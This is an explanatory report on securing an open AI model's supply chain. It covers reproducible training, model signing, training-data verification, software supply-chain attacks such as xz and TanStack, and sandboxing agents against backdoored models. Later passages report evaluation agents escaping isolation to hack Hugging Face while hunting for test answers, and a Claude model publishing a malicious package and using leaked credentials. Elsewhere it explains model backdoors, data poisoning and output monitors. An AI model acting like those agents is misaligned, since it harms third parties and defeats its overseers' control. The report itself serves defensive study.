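Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports that mismatches most often come from harmless details, namely the timestamps and file paths that build tools write into their output. Levsen works on making Debian, a major Linux distribution, reproducible. Contributors have fixed 4,347 related bugs over about 12 years. In May 2026, rebuilding produced identical copies of 95.6% of Debian 13's packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs and 97.2% of the next version's. Levsen has asked others to run their own rebuilding servers so that nobody has to trust his.

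The It's FOSS article *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reports that since 9 May Debian has kept packages that fail the reproducibility check out of its testing branch. Levsen describes a narrower rule, which blocks new packages that fail and packages that used to pass but no longer do. The release team can make exceptions, and older packages that never passed can stay for now.

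Rebuilding a program doesn't check the tools that everyone builds it with. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained this in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson described a compiler containing hidden code that inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the system's login program, and copied itself into every new version of the compiler. The attacker could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, so anyone reading the source would find nothing wrong. Everyone who used that compiler would build the same compromised login program, with matching hashes.

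David Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source specifies, but its machine code will differ from the suspect compiler's because another compiler produced it. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and was built by compiling that source with itself, the final output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways to escape detection.

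AI developers have a version of Thompson's problem when they use one model to make another. If a helper model with a hidden preference writes some of Wren's fine-tuning examples, the preference may pass to Wren, as happened between models in the owl experiment. Repeating the process with the same helper model would reproduce the flaw.

### Why two honest training runs differ

Training is much harder to reproduce than a software build, because the result of computer addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. The second calculation loses the 1 because 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the computer rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000.

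A graphics processor splits each long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different processors combine the parts in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of differing results. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice, and different manufacturers' random number generators produce different sequences from the same seed. Each training step builds on the last, so tiny differences accumulate. Two people who honestly follow the same recipe therefore end up with different weights, and comparing hashes shows only that the weights differ.

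Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine but not necessarily on a different kind of processor. This mode also slows training. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's scheduling method recovers some of the loss by making the affected part of the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast.

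Running a finished model has the same problem, because a server's answer to one user can depend on how many other requests it processes at the same time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical results in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a different method, in which the server answers at normal speed, checks the result, and redoes any part that doesn't match. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia processors, though only for the model's linear layers.

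### A training run that anyone can replay

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model whose training can be repeated exactly, step by step, on different hardware. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 data-centre processors. Gensyn's software, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip, including those in ordinary laptops. One published seed determines the order of the training text and all the random numbers.

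The team released the data, the code, a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor loads a checkpoint, repeats the work of all 48 processors one after another, and compares the resulting hash with the published one. If the trainer had used even one undisclosed document in that step, the hashes would differ.

Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about five times compared with ordinary optimised software, but their figures imply 6.7 times once the hashing done at every step of the real run is included. They used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the calculation to save time, because their reproducible 16-bit version was nearly nine times slower than the ordinary 16-bit version. Because of the slowdown, they trained their model, Open-1B, on a tenth as much text as the similar OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared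 with 31.9 for OLMo 2.

Checking every step once would take about as much computing as the original run, or 32,000 processor-hours. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. An attacker could pose as several volunteers and approve a bad step. A single honest auditor who checked that step could expose it, and anyone could confirm the mismatch, so the larger risk is that no honest auditor checks it.

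All of these audits also rely on RepOps, which is proprietary. A flaw hidden in it, like the one in Thompson's compiler, could give every auditor the same wrong result. A second library, written independently to follow the same rules, would provide a check similar to Wheeler's.

### Signed models

Many users need a simpler assurance, that the file they downloaded is the one Wren's maintainers released. A digital signature can provide it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that works with models of any format and size. The tool signs a list of the hashes of the model's files, so changing any file invalidates the signature. Signing adds very little work because the tool only has to read each file once.

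The tool can use Sigstore, a public signing service. Developers log in with an existing account instead of protecting a secret key for years, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking the signature to specify whose identity they expect. This matters because the attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models could have validly signed them under another name.

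Nvidia signs all of its own models in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's Kaggle hub on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. However, a hub that signs automatically will also sign a model uploaded by an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's account.

A signature doesn't show how a model was trained. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose of signing as detecting tampering after training. The signature also no longer applies once someone compresses the model, because compression changes every file. But compression should be much easier to reproduce than training. A volunteer who compresses Wren could publish the software version and settings, and anyone with the original weights could repeat the work and compare hashes. That would help the many people who download models from repackagers.

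An attestation is a signed statement about how, where or by whom an artifact was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a common framework for such statements. Its first build level requires the producer to supply a record of how they built the software. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, and the third also requires the service to prevent the build itself from forging it. For Wren, an attestation could record that a particular training job used code and data with certain hashes and produced weights with another hash. Users would not need to repeat the training, but they would have to trust the service that ran it. Attackers have also published malicious packages with valid attestations.

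### Publishing the data and checkpoints

Fully open releases give outsiders more to examine. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI published its OLMo 3 models, the largest with 32 billion weights, together with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Anyone who suspects a backdoor can search the data for a possible trigger, or test the checkpoints to find out when the behaviour first appeared. Publishing all this doesn't slow training, but storing and distributing it costs money.

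Retraining a model from its published recipe can't prove that the published data is complete. Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone with enough computers could follow the recipe of an OLMo model and get a similar model, but not the same one. If the weights differ slightly, nobody can tell from the difference alone whether the cause is rounding or 250 undisclosed documents.

### Looking for traces of the training data

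Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper check that doesn't need identical results. The trainer hands over the data in the order of training, the code and a series of checkpoints. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint with weights W, the checker computes

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

A model's memorisation of a piece of training data tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it and then fade. If the trainer invented the checkpoints or skipped much of the claimed data, these peaks will be missing or weaker.

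The trainer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one character of the data would change both. This stops a dishonest trainer from designing examples that push the weights towards a model made in some other way.

The new tests examine 1% of the data and add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. They describe the method as a first proposal. It requires the trainer to reveal everything to the checker, which is a serious obstacle for a company but not for Wren.

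The memorisation test can't find text that the trainer never declared. Large undeclared additions make the weights change more than usual between two checkpoints, so the checker can repeat that part of the training and compare the results. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens, which is roughly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

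### Spot checks and deposits

Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes Wren in 1,000 segments and secretly alters one. If the maintainers re-run ten segments at random, they have a 1% chance of including the altered one. To raise this to 95%, they would have to re-run 950. Even if they re-run the altered segment, they could mistake a small alteration for rounding error unless the training is exactly reproducible.

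The maintainers can discourage cheating by requiring a deposit that the volunteer loses if the maintainers catch an altered segment. If they catch a cheat with probability p, and a cheat who isn't caught gains G, cheating loses money on average when the deposit exceeds G(1 − p)/p. The table is based on ten random re-runs and a lazy volunteer who saves $1 per faked segment.

| Faked segments | Chance of being caught | Saving if not caught | Deposit needed |
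|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1 | $99 |
| 10 | 9.6% | $10 | $94 |
| 100 | 65% | $100 | $53 |

A $100 deposit would therefore discourage laziness on any of these scales. A lazy volunteer has to fake many segments to save much money, which makes them easy to catch, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter only one segment. If they expected to make $50,000 from it, the deposit would have to be nearly $5 million to deter them. No deposit may be enough for an attacker who isn't after money.

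### Finding the step where two runs disagree

Instead of re-running random segments, the maintainers could give the whole job to two volunteers and investigate only if their results differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle such a dispute without repeating the training. The method guarantees the right result if at least one volunteer is honest, whereas a majority vote requires most of them to be honest.

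Suppose two volunteers fine-tune Wren for 8,000 steps and report different final hashes. A referee, who could be a maintainer with an ordinary computer, asks each for the hashes of 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The hashes match up to step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800. Each volunteer repeats those 400 steps, reporting a hash every 20 steps, then repeats the 20 steps in which the hashes first differ, reporting one after every step. This identifies the disputed step after each volunteer has repeated only 420 steps, about 5% of the job.

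A training step consists of many smaller operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The volunteers report hashes for these too, and the referee recalculates the first operation on which they disagree. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The method works only if two honest volunteers always get identical results, so both have to use RepOps. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than ordinary software.

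| Task | Processor | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights | A100, 40 gigabytes | 67% |
| Training the same model | T4, 16 gigabytes | 374% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights | A100, 80 gigabytes | 126% |

Two volunteers fine-tuning the larger model would together use about 4.5 times as much processor time as one volunteer using ordinary software. These tests ran on single processors and used 32-bit arithmetic for both sides of each comparison. Open-1B slowed down more, probably in part because it was compared with faster 16-bit software.

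Optimistic verification reduces the cost further by accepting a result unless someone challenges it. Several blockchain systems, including Arbitrum and Optimism, already process transactions this way. For model training, someone still has to repeat the work to find out whether to challenge a result, and a project would have to pay them. If all the checkers are dishonest, or all rent machines from the same hacked data centre, the referee may accept a false result.

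### Checking answers from remote machines

Volunteers for INTELLECT-2 generated practice answers, and trusted machines did the training. A volunteer could have saved money by using a smaller model, or sabotaged the run by using an altered one. The project checked for both with a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025).

As the volunteer's machine writes an answer, it records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer every 32 tokens and packs each set into 258 bytes. A validator then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the activations. Checking an answer is much faster than generating it because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. The largest activations are the least affected by rounding, so the two machines don't need to get identical results.

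The validator rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ too much in size, or if smaller differences add up. Across several processors and software versions, honest answers had at most 28 such mismatches. Answers had at least 67 when the researchers secretly changed the instructions given to the model. The method made no errors in their tests, which included a model with 70 billion weights.

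In the INTELLECT-2 run, recording the activations slowed the volunteers' machines by only about 1% (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Trusted validators checked random samples of the work. Any volunteer whose file failed faced a financial penalty and removal from the project.

Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes from fine-tuning are much harder to detect than a different model. A lightly altered copy with a backdoor might therefore pass. The method also can't detect when a small model wrote the answer and the correct model only supplied the activations afterwards. To catch this, INTELLECT-2 separately checked whether the correct model would have been likely to choose those words.

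### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for an honest second volunteer or a trusted validator. The trainer runs the training program and produces a short mathematical proof that it ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the training, and some versions keep the data and weights secret.

Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. They cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network far smaller than Wren. Even if each of Open-1B's steps took no longer to prove, proving them all one after another would take more than two years. They conclude that such proofs are practical only for very small and very valuable tasks.

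### An authentic poisoned model

None of these methods can show whether the training data was safe. If Wren's maintainers accept a poisoned Breton dataset, the finished model will still pass every check of its authenticity: the signature will be valid, every step will replay exactly, and two honest volunteers will arrive at the same backdoored weights. Levsen makes the same point about software, that an insecure program remains insecure even if its build is reproducible.

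About 80% of Open-1B's training text came from the web, through public datasets that the team filtered only lightly. An auditor can confirm that the model trained on exactly those 332 million documents, except for some that the run never reached, but can't read them all to check whether someone planted 250 bad ones.

An exact record can still prevent some attacks that no scanner could find. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, the attacker secretly draws a network's random numbers from a skewed distribution. If a project publishes its seed and uses a standard generator, anyone can regenerate the numbers and check that they match.

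The record is also useful once someone suspects a problem. A signed contribution ties the data to an account, so the person behind the account can't later deny having sent the data.

Banerjee suggests that developers search for backdoors by running all the training data, from a tamper-proof copy, through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger, this sets off the backdoor without anyone having to guess the trigger. Developers would need some idea of which behaviour to look for, but Banerjee thinks that only a few kinds are truly dangerous. Running a model over its data takes roughly a third of the computing that training does, which is a lot for a full pretraining set but little for 40,000 Breton questions.

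If the search finds a backdoor, the maintainers can test earlier checkpoints to see when it appeared. Open-1B has about 800 checkpoints, so repeatedly halving the range would take about ten tests and narrow the backdoor's appearance to 100 steps of training, or some 350,000 documents. This works best when the poison arrived all at once, as a donated dataset might. If an attacker had scattered it across the web text, the backdoor could have developed gradually over the whole run.

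Finally, if a project has a record of which model each new one came from, it can work out what to recall. Wren's maintainers could identify every release that used the Breton dataset and warn the people who had built on those releases. On today's hubs, they would find only the descendants whose makers had chosen to name Wren as the parent.

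## Guarding against rogue and compromised maintainers

An exact record of Wren's training can't stop a bad release if the attacker is a maintainer. A maintainer can accept a poisoned dataset, swap the weights just before the upload and sign the result with the project's real key. Anyone who steals a maintainer's credentials can do much the same.

Defences against credential theft often fail against hostile maintainers. A thief has to act quickly, because the owner may notice and revoke the stolen credentials. A maintainer who turns against a project, or who joined it to attack it, can wait for years and explain away anything that looks odd. The other maintainers have no reason to revoke anyone's access until they work out who the attacker is.

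### The xz backdoor

The best-known hostile maintainer worked on xz, a compression tool that comes with nearly every Linux system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. In spring 2022, accounts with almost no other history online complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Many people suspect that the same person or group ran the Jia Tan account and the accounts that complained, but nobody has publicly established who it was.

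Version 5.6.0 of xz, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor written in program code, unlike the backdoors in model weights. Freund (2024) reported it 34 days later in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a post to a security mailing list. Freund develops the database PostgreSQL and said he was not a security researcher. He had noticed that ssh, the usual program for logging in to remote computers, was using too much processor time on a test version of Debian. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors.

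The ssh program doesn't use xz directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify ssh in a way that loads xz's library through a third component. Freund traced the delay to that library and found code that took over part of the login check. He thought this code probably let an attacker run commands on the machine without logging in.

Most of the malicious code was in two files that looked like test data. Developers test compression tools on damaged files, so unreadable files in the test folder seem normal, but no test in version 5.6.0 used these two. Jia Tan had added the instruction that activated them only to the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that distributions download, so reading the entire public source repository would not have revealed it.

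Freund thought it less likely that an attacker might have taken over the maintainer's computer, because the account had been active for weeks and had discussed "fixes" for the very errors that the backdoor caused. Signatures couldn't help either. Liguori (2024) replied on the same mailing list that the attacker clearly had the signing key and could easily have altered older releases too.

Few ordinary users had installed the bad versions by then. Most distributions that had adopted them had done so only in pre-release editions.

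### Stolen credentials and hijacked builds

Attackers have also got malicious releases into widely used AI packages without winning any maintainer's trust. They hit Ultralytics, which publishes software for YOLO, an image-recognition model whose files often set off pickle scanners; LiteLLM, which lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface; and Mistral, a French AI company whose packages connect programs to its models. The campaign that hit Mistral also hit TanStack, which makes tools for building websites.

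| Project | Malicious releases | Way in | Who noticed | Time exposed | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Four on PyPI, with a cryptocurrency miner | Contaminated build cache, then an old publishing token | Users | Over 12 hours | Unclear |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI releases that stole credentials | Publishing token exposed by a compromised dependency | Users, who sent 13 reports | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
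| TanStack, May 2026 | 84 versions of 42 npm packages, which stole credentials | Misconfigured workflow and contaminated build cache | An outside researcher | Unclear; first report after about 20 minutes | Unclear |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Nine versions of three npm packages and one PyPI release | Unknown for PyPI | A security company's scanner, for the npm packages | Unclear | Unclear |

One Ultralytics user reported that the code on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub, and another reported that the package was using all of a processor's capacity (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). The exposure time comes from *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024). A cryptocurrency miner is easy to notice because it has to use a lot of computing power to earn anything. Software that only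 copies passwords is harder to notice because it can finish in seconds.

The TanStack attack began with an unapproved pull request from a stranger. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind the framework for build attestations, a misconfigured workflow ran the stranger's code with TanStack's own privileges. That code placed malicious files in a cache, which stores files for later builds to reuse. The next run of the real release process loaded those files, and they stole the temporary credential used for publishing. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) reports that all 84 releases were published between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) gives the same times, based on TanStack's own review.

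The security company SafeDep reports in *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) that the campaign reached over 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. One of TanStack's packages normally has more than 3 million downloads a week. SafeDep found that the malware in the Mistral npm package it examined never started, because the installer looked for a file under the wrong name. The attacker had apparently reused a template written for TanStack.

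None of this malware was built to alter a model, but an attacker can use stolen credentials to do so. If someone on Wren's team had installed the bad LiteLLM release on a machine that held the project's publishing token for the hub, the attacker could have replaced Wren's weights.

Removing a bad release also doesn't undo thefts its malware has already carried out. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, traces a ransom incident to the TanStack attack on 11 May. Outside investigators started work on 1 June and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

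### What a valid attestation still proves

All 84 malicious TanStack releases carried valid attestations. SLSA confirms that the attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch, and that nobody could have distinguished them from those on genuine releases. This had already happened on PyPI with the first round of malicious Ultralytics releases. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), those releases went through the project's real release process, and their attestations accurately recorded this.

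The SLSA project disputes some reports that the TanStack packages met its third build level, which requires the build service to prevent forgery. It says that npm's attestations meet only the second level, and that the third would have blocked the attack by keeping builds from contaminating one another or reaching the publishing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the attacker did depend on both of those weaknesses. The project also accepts that no policy on attestations can help once hostile code is running inside a trusted release process, because the attestation then accurately describes a build that the maintainers never intended.

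A valid attestation therefore shows that a file came from the project's own release process, not that the file is safe. A missing attestation can be more informative. In the second round of the Ultralytics attack, the attacker published with an old token, and the releases had neither attestations nor any matching activity in the source repository. An installer could have rejected those releases automatically if it had a record that the project's releases normally came with attestations. The malicious Mistral release on PyPI matched no version in Mistral's repository and no run of Mistral's release process.

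Maintainers can also watch their own releases. Both workflow runs that published the TanStack malware failed because a test caught a problem, but by then the malware had already used the credential. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no alerts for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from outsiders, according to devtake.

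Independent rebuilding would probably have exposed the contaminated builds at TanStack and Ultralytics, since a machine that didn't share the cache would have produced different files. It would have worked less well against xz, because anyone who rebuilt xz from the official archive would have reproduced the backdoor. They would have had to compare the archive with the repository to find the line that appeared in only one of them.

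### The break-in at Hugging Face

Whoever controls a hub's servers could in principle replace the files of every project on it. In July 2026, a group of AI agents gained some of the access needed to do this. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. The models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might host.

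The agents got in by uploading datasets. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and flaws in that process let a dataset run code on the servers. OpenAI counted 41 servers on which the agents ran code. The attack used the same route as the Breton donation, but it targeted the hub itself and didn't require a model to train on the data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was responsible, reports that the company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the hub). It also states that the company had verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. The second assurance is stronger because it is based on the result of a check. It is also important because a tampered version of Hugging Face's Transformers library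 could run on the machines of anyone who used it to load a model.

The company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), is firmer about the models. It is based on about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. According to the timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, and no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

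OpenAI's later technical report broadly fits this, though it shows how much damage the agents could have done. They changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and opened a draft pull request, which never reached a release. They also used public dataset repositories to pass instructions and store stolen files, so the hub's assurance must mean that nobody altered other users' work. In one public dataset they found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users, all with write access. Anyone else who found them could probably have replaced those users' models without hacking anything.

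If the maintainers sign each release with a key that the hub doesn't hold, Wren's users don't have to rely entirely on the hub to verify it.

### Claude's upload to PyPI

Nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had also reached real systems during tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It registered with a disposable email address and published three versions of the package, which 15 real systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

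Willison (2026) reports that automated scanners got the package removed about an hour after publication. He also notes that the security company had installed the package because it routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. A scanner that runs suspicious code therefore needs a sandbox without useful credentials.

The model kept stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic concluded instead that the model had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

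The upload came from a stranger, so nobody would have installed it because they trusted the maintainer. It would have been far more dangerous under a name like LiteLLM's. PyPI now rejects email addresses it identifies as disposable, which adds a small obstacle for both people and agents.

### Controls on publishing

If every change needs a second maintainer's approval, an attacker can't make one with a single stolen account. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM attack similarly recommends that a person review each release before it goes out. SLSA's framework can record whether a change was reviewed, so that users can refuse releases that skipped review.

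The recent attacks would have bypassed much of this. TanStack's workflow ran the stranger's code before any review, and the malware then waited for a normal run of the release process, which a second maintainer would probably have approved. In the xz case, a reviewer might have asked why the project needed test files that no test used, but the activating line never appeared in the repository. If one person ran both the Jia Tan account and the accounts that complained, they could also have supplied the second approver. This is the Sybil problem again, and only maintainers who know each other outside the project can do much about it. A project with a single volunteer can't use two-person approval.

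Building releases automatically from the public repository would have helped more against Jia Tan. The activating line would then have had to appear in the repository, where anyone could see it, though Jia Tan might still have disguised it well enough to escape notice. For Wren, the equivalent is a training job that takes its code and data only from published versions, with nobody able to edit the weights between training and release.

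Short-lived credentials protect against the theft of publishing tokens. A traditional token works like a password that stays valid until someone revokes it. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI confirms which repository a request comes from and then gives the project's release process a temporary credential, so the maintainers have no permanent token to lose. This would have stopped the attack on LiteLLM, which adopted Trusted Publishing only afterwards. Ultralytics already used it when it was attacked, but had left an old token valid, which made the second round possible.

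Temporary credentials didn't protect TanStack, or Ultralytics in the first round of attacks, because the attackers had compromised the release process. These credentials are still worth having because they are easy to set up and free to use. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, more than 50,000 projects on PyPI now use Trusted Publishing, which issues temporary credentials for each release.

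### Controls on installing

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package that a program needs. If Wren's training script has one, the installer ignores new releases and rejects any file whose hash has changed. Version numbers alone give less protection, because the installer can't detect a file that differs from the one the maintainers reviewed.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM were downloaded about 780 times a minute, while the package is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of installs were fetching the newest version. The rest were set to use an older version and so avoided the malware. However, a lock file protects a project only until someone updates it, and anyone who updated theirs during the two and a half hours when the malicious versions were available would have recorded the hash of a malicious release.

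A waiting period covers that gap. PyPI suggests setting installers to ignore any release less than three days old. LiteLLM's bad releases stayed available for 2 hours 32 minutes, and those of telnyx, a second package that the same campaign hit, for 3 hours 42 minutes. Ultralytics' longer exposure was probably also well within three days.

Users can still discover malware in time if most of them, but not all, wait three days before installing a new release. The first report on LiteLLM came after 79 minutes. Suppose that time depended only on how many people had installed the release. If nine in ten of those people had waited three days, the first report would have taken about 13 hours, still before they installed it. It would have taken more than three days only if fewer than about one in 55 had installed the release immediately. Security companies also examine new uploads without waiting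 for victims, as they did with Claude's package.

A three-day waiting period would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for 34 days. The much longer delay before new versions reach the stable editions of Linux distributions protected most users. But waiting can also leave users exposed, because a new release may fix a flaw that attackers are already using. According to PyPI, two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

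### How fast a registry can respond

Since 2024, PyPI's administrators have been able to quarantine a project, which makes it hard to install while someone investigates (PyPI, 2024). In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, handling 66% within four hours and 92% within 24, so at least 160 took longer than a day (PyPI, 2025). These figures cover all kinds of malicious packages, most of which have few users.

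Even four hours is long enough for malware in a popular package to spread widely. At LiteLLM's rate, each extra hour would have added another 47,000 downloads of the malware. More than half of the time the malware was available had passed before anyone reported it. If PyPI had quarantined the package as soon as it received the first report, there would still have been about 62,000 downloads, assuming a steady rate.

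PyPI now has a pool of trusted reporters whose reports can trigger a quarantine automatically. Their reports triggered the quarantine of telnyx, but it took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM. One case isn't enough to judge the system's usual speed. The time before the first report may be harder to shorten, and only better scanning or more attentive users can do that.

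This work depends on very few people. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook says that PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, who gets help from volunteers and outside reporters. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, pays the engineer's salary. Users published 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day, so nobody can inspect them all by hand.

The case for paying maintainers of individual projects rests more on judgement than measurements. Collin was tired, unpaid and under pressure to hand over work, and Jia Tan benefited from all three. A second maintainer, this one paid, might have removed the need for a stranger's help and could have spent time checking releases. But money wouldn't have fixed TanStack's workflow unless it had paid for someone to look for that kind of mistake, and an attacker can also apply for a paid position.

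### Do many eyes help?

Supporters of open source have long argued that if enough people can look at a program, someone will find its flaws, and they often cite xz as an example. Freund could trace a strange delay through three pieces of software because all of them were open. He then published his findings, along with another developer's extract of the malicious code and a third developer's script for detecting it. With a closed program, he might have had to report a slow login to the manufacturer and wait for it to investigate.

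But Freund found the backdoor because, as a user, he investigated a half-second delay. Nobody had found it by reading the code, and a better-written backdoor might not have caused the delay. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* compares this with a 2021 case in which a user of the testing service Codecov noticed that a script didn't match its published checksum. Both discoveries needed someone to notice a difference and be able to investigate it. Having many users makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

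Outsiders have fewer ways to notice tampering in weights than in code. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI advised projects not to accept binary files that reviewers can't read, and gave xz as the reason. A model project can't follow that advice, because its main product is a binary file of several gigabytes. A backdoored Wren would also run as fast as a clean one, because it would do the same number of multiplications, and its benchmark scores could look normal.

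Outsiders can still scan published weights or search published training data, but they need specialised tools and usually some idea of what to look for. Even the people who solved Jane Street's challenge knew in advance that the models had backdoors.

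## Limiting damage and withdrawing a bad contribution

Suppose the stranger's version of Wren contained a backdoor but passed every test, and the maintainers released it. A company now runs it as a coding agent that reads files, writes code and executes commands. Only the attacker knows the trigger. When the trigger appears, the agent will try to download and run the attacker's program, as Hu and colleagues' agents did.

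### Controlling what the agent can do

The company can protect itself without finding the trigger. Hu and colleagues point out that the agent still has to run a command, whatever sets off the backdoor, and the company can control which commands run. They consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data. Controlling commands is especially useful when the trigger is an ordinary file path, because an agent can't do its job without file paths in its instructions.

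Isolation limits damage most directly. An agent in a sandbox that can connect only to the company's own code server may still issue the harmful command, but the download fails. Minimal permissions reduce the damage from anything that does run. For example, the company can give the agent credentials that let it propose changes but not publish releases.

The company can also screen each command, either against a list of permitted commands or with a classifier, and ask a person to approve the risky ones. If the agent ran 500 commands a day and each took 20 seconds to check, approving all of them would take almost three hours, and the person would probably soon stop reading carefully. Asking only about downloads, deletions and payments might reduce the number to ten a day.

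All of these limits work only if someone sets them up correctly. Claude's malicious package reached PyPI because a configuration mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet. Exceptions also weaken the limits, since an agent that is allowed to install packages from a public registry can install an attacker's package.

They do little when the harm is in the answer itself. If Wren leaves a security check out of a bank's code, the agent has only edited and submitted a file, as the company asked. The company can review and test the code as if a stranger had written it, which would catch some flaws, whether they came from a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. Biased advice is harder to catch because recommending a particular bank may be reasonable in any single answer, so someone would have to compare many answers to notice the pattern.

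### Watching for memorised output

A program can also monitor the model's output as it appears. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model produces a memorised response with unusual certainty. In the paper's example, an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with one fixed response, and the model goes through the data three times. It therefore trains on that response 3,000 times, but on each clean example only three times.

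At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. In ordinary sentences, the top probability drops wherever several words would fit. ConfGuard stops the output when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using five kinds of trigger and one response per prompt. The table gives average recall, followed by the average false-positive rate.

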